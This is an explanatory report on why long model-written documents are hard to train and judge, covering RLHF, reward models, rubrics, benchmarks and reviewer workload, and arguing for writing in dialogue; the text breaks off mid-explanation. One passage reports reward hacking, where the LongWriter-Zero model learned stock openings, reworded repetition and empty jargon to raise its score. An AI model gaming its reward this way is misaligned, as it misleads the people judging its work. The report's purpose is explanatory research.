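# Writing long documents with language models: why the results are hard to train and judge, and how dialogue divides the work

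## Background: open-ended writing and learning from human judgments

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People use such models for emails, summaries and code, and also for long documents such as reports, essays, stories and research reviews. "Long" here means roughly 2,000 words or more of generated text that a reader judges as a whole. Whoever asks for a short email can easily read and correct it before sending it. But the reader of a long document may not have time to check everything, and no program can determine whether the document is good. This makes it hard to train models to write long documents well and to find out whether they do. One proposed remedy is for the person and the model to write the document piece by piece in dialogue, instead of having the model produce it all at once.

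Suppose an official in a river town asks a model for a 15,000-word report on the town's flood defences. The official wants to know what walls, embankments and pumps the town has, what state they are in, where water would get in first, what the options cost and what the council should do. The model can write the report in minutes. The official then needs about an hour to read it, and more time to check the figures.

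### How a model learns to write

OpenAI set the standard training recipe in 2022 with its InstructGPT models. Developers have since added stages, but they still use the original steps, and Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, opens with them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering requests. The RLHF Book shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of dated news items. If asked for the flood report, a model like this might well continue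 with the rest of a council agenda.

In the next step, people write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This teaches the model to answer requests instead of rambling, but imitation is an imprecise way to teach quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the imitation objective treats inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym alike, as departures from the demonstration. It also pushes the model to copy weak demonstrations along with strong ones.

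So developers collect comparisons. A rater, a person the developer asks to judge outputs, reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having raters rank four to nine outputs at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The usual reason for preferring comparisons, as Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The model can still learn from a comparison when both answers are wrong and the rater picks the less wrong one.

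Raters cannot read every output the rest of training will produce, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a request and an output and returns a single number predicting how well raters would like that output relative to others. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the model that had already learned from demonstrations. They removed the layer that predicts tokens and had the model output a score instead.

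The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

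The reward arrives only when the text is complete, which matters a good deal for long documents. Stiennon and colleagues scored only finished summaries, which ran to fewer than 48 tokens, a few dozen words at most. The InstructGPT setup likewise used one request, one response and one score. Developers who applied it unchanged to the flood report would get one score for 15,000 words.

Since late 2024, a growing share of training effort has gone to a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an ordinary program gives the score by checking whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, recommends it wherever possible because the program scores consistently, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for models to exploit than a learned reward model. The guide advises making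 a task checkable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

### From scores to preferences

The reward model's scores need some connection to what raters actually do, which is choose between pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the connection from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each item a positive "strength". The chance that a judge prefers one item to another is then the first item's share of their combined strength. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the trick is to write each strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a score, and the score can be any number at all. If output A has score a and output B has score b:

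P(rater prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^a. If the two drafts have equal scores, the probability that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 point, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A.

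Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore means "likely to beat something that scores 2" rather than "good".

The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is largest when the model confidently favored the other response. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below.

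In the reinforcement learning step, Stiennon and colleagues also subtract something from the reward:

total reward = score − β × log(probability of the text under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets the weight of the second term, which discourages the writing model from drifting far from where it began. This keeps some variety in what the model writes and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict raters' judgments.

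This assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that people's preferences shift with framing and over time, can be circular when the things being compared are complex, and cover many qualities that the reward model reduces to one number. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that worked early and stayed in use.

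### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no automatic test that settles which is best. Thousands of different programs can sort a list, but if someone only wants a program that sorts correctly, a test settles the matter and the task isn't open-ended. If they also want code that colleagues will find pleasant to maintain, no test settles which program is best, so the task is open-ended. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality seems to lie on a continuum. Whether a task is open-ended therefore depends on the standard used to judge the answers, and the same request can be open-ended for one person and not for another.

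Askell and colleagues found that the distinction between ranked and pass-or-fail tasks mattered for training. They compared how well models could pick out good outputs after learning either by imitating good examples or from pairs of better and worse ones. Learning from pairs worked clearly better on tasks with a ranked scale of quality, such as summarising an article, but the two methods did about equally well on pass-or-fail tasks. The models were from 2021, and they acknowledge that sorting tasks into the two groups took some judgment.

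Much of what people ask of models is open-ended. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorised, against about 18% for classification and question answering, where automatic measures work best. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) puts the open-ended share of real use at 56.4%, citing Chatterji and colleagues (2025), but that figure includes advice and explanations, so the close match may be partly luck. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort short requests from real chat logs and got 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 with a single valid answer. They then had 25 people judge each of a set of response pairs. The judges often disagreed, roughly as one would expect when several answers are good in different ways.

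An open-ended task need not be hard. A limerick for a colleague's birthday is easy to write, but people have to judge how good it is. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check it line by line if it is written in a formal language. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that a program that checks answers gives the same output the same reward every time, whereas a reward that comes from human preferences carries the disagreements of the people who supplied it.

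A request can be vague without being open-ended. If the official asks "How high did the river get last winter?", the model can't answer without knowing which gauge the official means, but once it asks, there is a right answer. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for models, gives a criterion for a well-specified task: two experts who read the description should each be able to write a checking program, and any solution that passes one should pass the other. The flood report fails this however many questions the model asks first. Two engineers who are told the budget, the audience and the time horizon will still write different marking schemes, because they disagree about what a good report does. The original request is also vague, and asking about the budget helps, but it doesn't turn the report into a task with a right answer. Jiang and colleagues' data support this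 distinction, since they rewrote ambiguous requests for clarity and still had 26,070 open-ended ones.

Length alone doesn't make a task open-ended either. Copying out a table of 20,000 river-gauge readings may produce more text than the flood report, but a program can check the copy against the original in less than a second.

Most real documents are mixtures, which puts some strain on the definition. Take a legal contract. A program can confirm that every defined term has a definition, that the payments add up, and that clause 14 doesn't send the reader to a clause 32 that isn't there. It can't settle whether the contract puts the risk of delay on the right party, or which of two wordings would hold up better in a dispute five years from now. (The lawyer may not know that either.)

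Software can check some parts of a novel chapter, such as its word count or whether a character's name has changed, but few of the parts that matter. Lambert uses a smaller example for teaching, a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Code can check the first letters, but it can't judge whether the poem is good.

A literature review is the easiest of these documents to check. With enough effort, one could verify that each cited paper exists and that each quotation and number is correct. But most of what a reader wants from a review is a good choice of which papers to discuss and how much weight to give them. These checks don't assess that choice, so a review can mislead by what it leaves out even when every sentence is accurate.

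All three count as open-ended because passing every check doesn't make the whole document good. A contract with broken cross-references is bad, but one whose references all work may be bad too. A developer also can't score the uncheckable qualities separately and add up the scores, because improving one quality can worsen another. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes several interacting qualities in writing, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an output may meet some parts of a request while missing others. The flood report is most like the literature review. The report's wall heights and pump capacities have right answers, but its recommendation doesn't, or at least not one that a program can look up.

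The report is also long, and the combination makes judging it laborious. Scalable oversight is the problem of producing a good training signal on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, because evaluation takes too long or requires expertise they lack. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, give the example of summarising a whole sub-field of science. One could instead use something easier to measure, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, but they warn that such measures usually match the real goal less well, and that training a model hard on them can have unintended consequences. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had earlier imagined training a model to write fantasy novels. The user would have to read each novel to the end before scoring it, so they proposed that other models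 help by summarising the plot or assessing the prose. Their approach assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

### The argument for dialogue

Writing in dialogue is a different response to the same problem. The case for it has six premises, which researchers have mostly put forward separately.

1. Training and evaluation need a signal of which output is better.
2. For open-ended documents, that signal comes from readers.
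3. Readers' judgments become costlier and less reliable as documents get longer.
4. So judgments of whole long documents are a poor signal.
5. A person can judge and correct short turns one at a time.
6. Good turns add up to a good document.

The conclusion is that the person and the model should write the document in dialogue.

A turn is one message from the person together with the model's reply. In the flood example, the official might first ask for a list of the town's defences and strike out an embankment that the council removed years ago, before asking for an account of the pumps. Correcting the list first keeps the mistake out of the chapter on costs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected early feedback in similar conversations, where people chose between two replies.

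"Readers" in premise 2 means paid raters as well as users like the official. It also includes people indirectly when a reward model does the scoring, since the model learns to score from comparisons that people made. Developers also use language models as judges. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, train a model to write long research reports this way, on the grounds that reliable reference answers and automatic measures are often unavailable for such work. In this argument, such a judge is a substitute for a reader, and its value depends on how well it agrees with careful readers.

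Human judgments of longer documents could be less reliable in two ways. They may become noisier, with random errors that average out when enough people judge the same document. Or they may become biased, with errors that raters share, such as a preference for confident prose. Adding raters reduces noise but not bias, so it matters which of them grows with length.

The argument also covers both training, where raters judge turns to improve the model, and use, where the official judges turns to improve a particular report. These don't have to involve the same way of writing. A developer could train a model on short turns and then sell it as a tool that writes whole reports from a single request, or train it on whole reports and have people use it in conversation. The stated conclusion is about how people and models should write, so the training half of the argument supports it only if models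 get better at writing in the way they practised.

Premises 1 to 4, even if all are true, establish only that there is a difficulty. They would support model judges or Leike and colleagues' assistants just as well. The case for dialogue in particular depends on the claims that people can judge and correct short turns and that good turns make a good document. The second claim has to rule out an ordinary kind of failure, in which the official approves every section of the flood report as it arrives, but the finished report recommends raising the east wall in one chapter and budgets for its demolition in another.

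## Why long outputs are hard to train

Even if raters never tired or made mistakes, a developer would find it harder to train a model on their judgments of 15,000-word flood reports than on their judgments of emails. One score has to cover a great deal of text, nearly every draft has a flaw, and there are few good long documents to imitate. Developers have found partial remedies, but most need more judging or a different kind of judging.

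### One judgment for thousands of tokens

A comparison of two drafts has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the reward model already scores one draft 2 points higher, which gives that draft an 88% chance of being preferred, the rater's choice carries about half a bit on average. A ranking of nine outputs carries more, up to 18 bits or about two per output, because nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways. That is still very little for a document of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words), since training has to make each of those tokens more or less likely.

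Researchers call the problem of working out which choices earned a reward credit assignment. In the usual setup, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score for the whole text. The training algorithm then has to spread that score back over everything before it. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does this bluntly. The model writes several outputs for the same request, and each output gets an "advantage":

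advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four flood reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best has an advantage of about +1.3 and the worst about −1.3. Training makes every token in the best report more likely, including a sentence about a pumping station that doesn't exist, and every token in the worst less likely, including its excellent chapter on the east wall.

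With enough reports, training corrects this, because reports with invented pumping stations score slightly lower on average. But it can take a lot of reports. If a report has 100 paragraphs that vary in quality independently and count equally towards the score, one paragraph accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and the other 99 are noise that hides its effect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far. A sudden drop in the prediction points to the passage responsible, but the network has to learn from the same end-of-text scores. *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems that grow with output length: more variable rewards, noisier updates and less stable training.

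Models can learn from sparse rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also gives one mark at the end, often after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming. Marking in those fields takes little compute and is consistent, so the developer can average over a huge number of attempts. But a person or a model has to read each flood report to score it.

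Some qualities, such as organisation and consistency, also can't be located in any one passage because they depend on how distant passages relate to each other. *Writer-R1* therefore scores and updates on whole texts. When two chapters contradict each other about the east wall, neither may be wrong by itself, so it isn't obvious which should lose the reward.

### Nearly every draft has a fault

Suppose each paragraph of a 100-paragraph report has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. Then:

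chance that the report has no serious fault = 0.98^100 ≈ 13%

If a rater compares two such reports chosen at random, both have a serious fault about 75% of the time. Only one does in 23% of pairs, and neither does in fewer than 2%. A one-paragraph email from the same model is clean, meaning free of serious faults, 98% of the time. To get 90% of the long reports clean, the developer would have to cut the fault rate per paragraph from 2% to about 0.1%.

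The 2% is invented for the example, and real mistakes aren't independent. A wrong wall height in chapter 1 tends to reappear in the chapter on costs. If mistakes affect five paragraphs in a row but still affect 2% of paragraphs overall, about 67% of reports have no mistakes. The 13% is therefore not a forecast for any real model, but at any fixed rate of mistakes, longer documents are less likely to be free of them.

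A rater can still pick the less flawed of two reports, but has to weigh an invented pumping station against a missing cost estimate, and the recorded preference doesn't show which flaw decided the choice. Wu, Hu and colleagues had this problem even with answers of only about 100 words. Their reward model for overall preference agreed with the human choice in 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A reward model that compared only how complete the answers were reached 70.9%. Annotators also agreed with each other more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

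### Few long documents to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning, or training on demonstrations, kept outputs short for some years. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) tested eight models on requests for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None could write much more than 2,000 words, though some models of the time could read over 100,000 tokens.

LongWriter tested whether the length of the answers in a model's training data limits the length of what it writes. The study took 180,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of GLM-4, a Chinese language model, and made three versions of the set, leaving out examples with answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. Models trained on these sets wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Only 0.1% of the examples in the full set had answers longer than 2,000 words, whereas users explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words in over 1% of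 the prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations.

Long demonstrations are scarce partly because they take so long to write. Wu, Hu and colleagues cite a figure of 15 minutes for a person to write one reference answer of about 65 words. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write long demonstrations instead. It outlined each document, with a word count for each paragraph, then wrote the paragraphs in order, using everything written so far as context. This produced 6,000 documents of 2,000 to 32,000 words. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with them could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. On requests for more than 4,000 words, its score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100, and the quality score GPT-4o gave it rose from 72 to 77.

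So the 2,000-word ceiling came from the training data, and better data removed it. But a model that imitates GPT-4o's documents also picks up GPT-4o's habits. Bai and colleagues noticed that the documents sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs or summarised too often. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a later project by some of the same researchers, criticises synthetic demonstrations for being monotonous and for limiting quality to that of the model that wrote them.

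Hitting a requested length is still difficult, at least for small models. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters estimate the length of summaries they had just written. The errors grew with the length of the summary, even between 100 and 400 tokens. Inserting a running count after each sentence, which required no training, cut one model's average miss from 61 words to 21.

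### Rewards for sentences

If one score at the end is too sparse, a developer can give rewards along the way. Wu, Hu and colleagues built three reward models for answers to factual questions. One checks each clause-sized piece for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checks each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and a third scores the complete answer for missing information. Rewards from the clause and sentence checkers are +1 for no error and −1 for an error, and they fall on the last token of the piece they concern:

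reward at a token = sum of (weight × score) for every piece that ends there − penalty for drifting from the starting model

The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A relevant but false one-clause sentence therefore gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its end, however good the rest of the answer is.

The dataset had 3,853 training questions, each with source passages. The model first learned from demonstrations for 1,000 of them, and annotators marked the errors in its answers to the rest. For the baseline, the same starting model was trained on the same annotators' overall preferences. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, judges rated the sentence-reward model's answer better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. The sentence-reward model also made fewer factual errors and left out less information. The overall margin is small, but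 the baseline had the advantage of being trained directly on overall preferences.

This comparison changes two things, since the new rewards are both more local and split by type of error. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of local rewards by considering only one type of error, toxic language, in texts of at most 48 tokens. Rewarding each sentence lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward at the end, and took fewer training steps. This is fairly direct evidence that locating the error helps.

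The separate rewards also conflicted with each other. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the relevance checker, answers grew by about three quarters because the model started copying long passages from the sources. When they removed the fact checker instead, the model answered directly but made things up. Someone has to choose how much weight each reward gets, and that choice changes how the model writes.

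### Rewards for structure

Kim and colleagues tried to reward the organisation of an essay, which sentence-by-sentence checks cannot detect. In one version, a 72-billion-parameter model scores each essay from 0 to 5 for logical flow, organisation and balance. In the other, software parses the essay into a tree of rhetorical relations, such as cause or contrast, and a classifier uses the text and the tree to estimate whether a human wrote it. This estimate is the reward given at the end of the essay. To ease credit assignment, the method adds a small reward at each token that belongs to a pattern more typical of human writing than of model writing.

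They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 26,013 essay prompts. The baseline was the same model trained with an existing, ordinary reward model built from human preferences. GPT-4o compared 700-token essays on 1,000 prompts and favoured the structure-trained models, especially the one trained on the trees. The tree-trained model's summaries of US government reports also shared more words with expert-written ones, scoring 55.9 on a standard overlap measure against the baseline's 53.3.

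These gains are in organisation, and a well-organised essay can still be wrong. One sample essay from Kim and colleagues, with a target of 1,000 tokens, names John Stuart Mill as a leading proponent of moral relativism, but Mill was a utilitarian who thought there was a single standard of right and wrong. The essay has a clear line of argument and plenty of connecting words, but the reward did not include a check on the claim about Mill. The marks for flow, organisation and balance are also rough, since the marking model's scores correlated at only about 0.4 to 0.5 with human graders' scores for school essays.

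### Reinforcement learning on very long outputs

*LongWriter-Zero* takes nearly the opposite approach to credit assignment. Wu, Bai and colleagues let a 32-billion-parameter model write up to 14,000 tokens, then score the finished text. They skip long demonstrations and combine three rewards:

- For length, another model first predicts a suitable range for the request. A 3,000-word essay has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, anything inside it earns 1, and a 1,350-word attempt earns 0.5.
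- For writing quality, a reward model trained on human-labelled comparisons scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- For format, a checker looks for a planning section followed by an answer, and penalises repetition.

They converted each reward to an advantage within its group and averaged the three advantages, so that no single reward dominated. The prompts came from real chat logs. Before the reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and other long writing.

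The main test, Arena-Write, has 100 writing requests and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on wins and losses against six other models. Models trained to imitate long demonstrations scored 964, or 971 with the extra reading. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 1,221, or 1,447 with the extra reading, so the extra reading helped far more there than with imitation. The planning section raised the score even more. A model trained with the same rewards but without planning or the extra reading scored only 668, well below the models trained by imitation.

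There are two reasons to discount the size of these gains. Only 40% of the Arena-Write requests call for more than 2,000 words. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the model from which Wu, Bai and colleagues had built their writing reward, so the two may well score writing similarly. In comparisons, GPT-4.1 and three human annotators also favoured *LongWriter-Zero*, though the humans judged more of them ties.

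The model also learned to raise its score without improving its writing. Some stories opened with a stock phrase such as "Early morning...", which the writing reward scored highly. Elsewhere the model repeated earlier passages with slight rewording to reach the target length, or used sophisticated terms that added nothing. Extra checks for repetition reduced this but didn't end it. The writing reward also doesn't check detailed facts, which is a serious gap for a flood report.

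### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which someone scores an output one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a training reward. A model judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For example, a rubric for a flood report might have two essential criteria (list every pumping station and give the cost of every option), one important criterion (identify where water would get in first) and one optional criterion (include a map). A report that meets all of these except the costs scores 2.0 / 3.0, or about 0.67. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

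Their data were about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. A 7-billion-parameter model then produced 16 answers per question and trained on the rewards. The baselines used the same model but had the judge give each answer a single score from 1 to 10. On a held-out set of 1,000 health conversations, which doctors' rubrics scored, the results were:

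| Reward in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric for each question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric helped a lot, but giving the judge a good answer for comparison helped about as much. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on a reference (34.8%). A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than rubrics written for each question. The rubric-trained model also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's preferences hardly matter, so it had learned more than how to get high scores from the judge.

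Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a version that replaces the formula above with a judge that sees the full rubric and gives one overall score. They found fixed weighted sums more brittle, which bears on whether separate scores can add up to a judgment of the whole. Their answers were also short for this subject, with a limit of 3,584 tokens.

*Writer-R1* applies rubrics to writing. A model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for a request, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what each level of performance looks like. The writing model sees this rubric before it starts. After training on 19,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests for which a small critic model scores the responses. Scores from four human experts using the same criteria rose from 0.546 to 0.708.

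Most of that WritingBench gain came before any reinforcement learning. Choosing demonstrations by rubric and showing the rubric to the writing model raised the score to 0.816, and reinforcement learning then added 0.047. The quality of the rubric made a large difference. When a model wrote the whole rubric in one go, fine-tuning with it scored slightly lower than fine-tuning without a rubric (0.719 against 0.725).

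Other work from 2026 deals with research reports. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing the rubric as a research task, since deciding what a good answer should cover requires knowing the subject. It gets competitive results on six benchmarks with only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. The model being trained can also write its own rubrics, with the best overall results in the third round. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search to the rubric score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer, because a pass-or-fail mark accepts a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning.

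### Following instructions over 16,000 and 32,000 tokens

These experiments mostly measure whether a judge likes the text. Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, measured whether models still follow instructions deep into a long output. Models had to write a diary for a year, a year of menus, a plan for every floor of a skyscraper or a plan for every block of a city. The request specified certain details, for example a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. Each scenario had a version that called for about 16,000 tokens and one that called for about 32,000. (The flood report would be around 20,000.)

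The overall score is the share of entries the model completed multiplied by the share of special instructions it followed. GPT-4o-mini had the best score at 16,000 tokens, 32.4%, because it completed 97.0% of the entries but followed only 33.4% of the instructions. The best score at 32,000 tokens was 16.6%, from Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2-72B fell from 25.5% to 14.4% between the two lengths. Accuracy began to fall after about 4,000 tokens, models had the most trouble with recurring instructions, and around 45% of long outputs were noticeably repetitive.

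An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the *LongWriter* demonstrations wrote more than almost any other model, averaging nearly 20,000 words on the 32,000-token tasks it largely completed. Yet it scored only 6.5% and 3.7% at the two lengths, compared with 20.6% and 16.0% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The long demonstrations had taught it to continue writing without teaching it to keep track of the requirements.

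Those models date from 2024, and models have improved a good deal since. On WritingBench, *Writer-R1* reports 0.743 for Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, compared with 0.837 for GLM-5.1 and 0.859 for Kimi-K2, two newer Chinese models. Stronger models have come out since then. But WritingBench mostly tests the quality of much shorter pieces, so these gains don't show how much of the decline between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens remains. Longer outputs also don't necessarily score better. On another benchmark in the same study, the 8-billion-parameter *Writer-R1* model averaged 1,835 words and scored 0.733, while a competing model averaged 9,498 words and scored 0.579.

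### What a person or a model still has to judge

The remedies with the most local rewards have the least evidence on long documents. Wu, Hu and colleagues' annotators took about six minutes to mark the errors in a roughly 100-word answer. At that pace, marking up the flood report would take about 15 hours. The pace may be different for the report because the annotators spent part of their time reading source passages, although the report has sources too.

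*LongWriter-Zero* avoids that labour by scoring whole texts, but its writing reward still comes from people's comparisons of outputs. If those people missed factual errors, the reward model could not learn about them.

With rubrics, an expert can write the criteria or a reference answer once, before the model has written anything, and a model judge can then apply them to every attempt. This takes little expert work for a medical question with a known good answer. For the flood report, an engineer would first have to write something close to a flood report, or the developer would have to accept the weaker rubrics that come without a reference. The judge would also have to read 240,000 words to score sixteen attempts at a single request, and the result would be only as good as its understanding of documents that long.

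The criteria also have to be written before anyone has seen the faults. Nobody would think to put "does not budget for demolishing the wall that chapter 3 raises" on a checklist. A general item such as "the chapters do not contradict each other" would cover it, but whoever applies that item has to read the whole report and remember chapter 3 when they reach the budget.

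## How much text a reader can review, and how reliably

The third premise of the argument for dialogue is that longer documents take more effort to judge and that readers judge them less reliably. Simple arithmetic supports the first claim. The second is harder to establish because studies of raters mostly compare different people or different ways of asking for judgments, with texts of about the same length.

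### An hour to read, much longer to check

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults fall between 175 and 300.

At the average speed, one reading of the 15,000-word flood report takes 63 minutes, and a comparison of two drafts takes 126. Raters would need about 21,000 hours to read the drafts for 10,000 such comparisons. That is ten years of full-time work for one person, or 13 weeks for each of 40 people, roughly the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. The same number of comparisons would take 280 hours with 200-word replies. The reports take 75 times as long to compare because they are 75 times as long, but each comparison still yields at most one bit of information.

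Ranking several drafts at once reduces the reading time per comparison. A rater who reads nine reports on the same flood defences spends about nine and a half hours and produces 36 pairs, or one pair every 16 minutes. But to rank the ninth report against the first, the rater has to remember a report read more than a working day earlier. Speed-reading doesn't solve the problem either. Brysbaert cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

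Checking takes much longer than reading. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had annotators check summaries of science fiction stories against the stories, one clause-sized piece at a time. The median time was 41 seconds per piece, but 116 seconds for each of the first five, while the annotators were still getting to know the story. If a piece is about ten words long, the flood report has 1,500 of them, and checking them at 41 seconds each would take 17 hours. That is close to the 15 hours implied by the pace of Wu, Hu and colleagues' annotators. Both figures are rough because they are extrapolated from texts of a page or less.

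*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how long experts take to review whole pieces of professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal memo or building a sales forecast. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled deliverables from models and human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task averaged 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. An expert took 404 minutes on average to produce the deliverable, worth $361, so the first review took about a quarter as long as the work itself. These times include more than reading, since many of the deliverables are slides or spreadsheets and graders also had reference files to consult.

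Review time matters to users as well as developers. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human expert's. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the experts. But with w at 39% and a human reviewing every result, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. With GPT-4o, for which w was 12.5%, the process was slower than working without the model. If each review still took 109 minutes, even a model that succeeded every time would speed up the work less than fourfold.

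The formula is pessimistic in assuming that an expert with a flawed draft starts again, since they would usually correct it. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) recorded how long experts took on the same tasks when they used AI, including the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. On an average weighted towards occupations that make up more of the economy, they spent about 23% less time than experts working alone, which is a small saving given how fast the model writes.

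Checking time depends on more than the length of the text. In *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six groups each reviewed 50 question-answer pairs about financial documents, taking between 2 and 11 minutes per pair. The group with the longest documents needed about 4 minutes, while another, with documents little more than half as long, needed about 10. This second group reviewed government fiscal bulletins, where an answer often has to connect a policy to an amount and a period. Different people reviewed each set, so its extra time could reflect a harder subject or slower readers. The answers were also short, so the lengths compared here are those of the source documents.

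This suggests that the time needed to check the flood report depends on how many claims the official has to trace and how far away the evidence is. A page of river-gauge readings could take longer to verify than a chapter on the history of the east wall.

### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually gauge reliability by giving several raters the same texts and counting how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because raters also agree by luck. Suppose two raters each mark 100 paragraphs of the flood report as sound or faulty, and each marks 90 as sound. Two people who handed out those marks at random would both say "sound" about 81 times and both say "faulty" about once, so they would agree on 82 paragraphs without reading any of them. If the real raters agree on 85, they have barely beaten luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible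 improvement over luck they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

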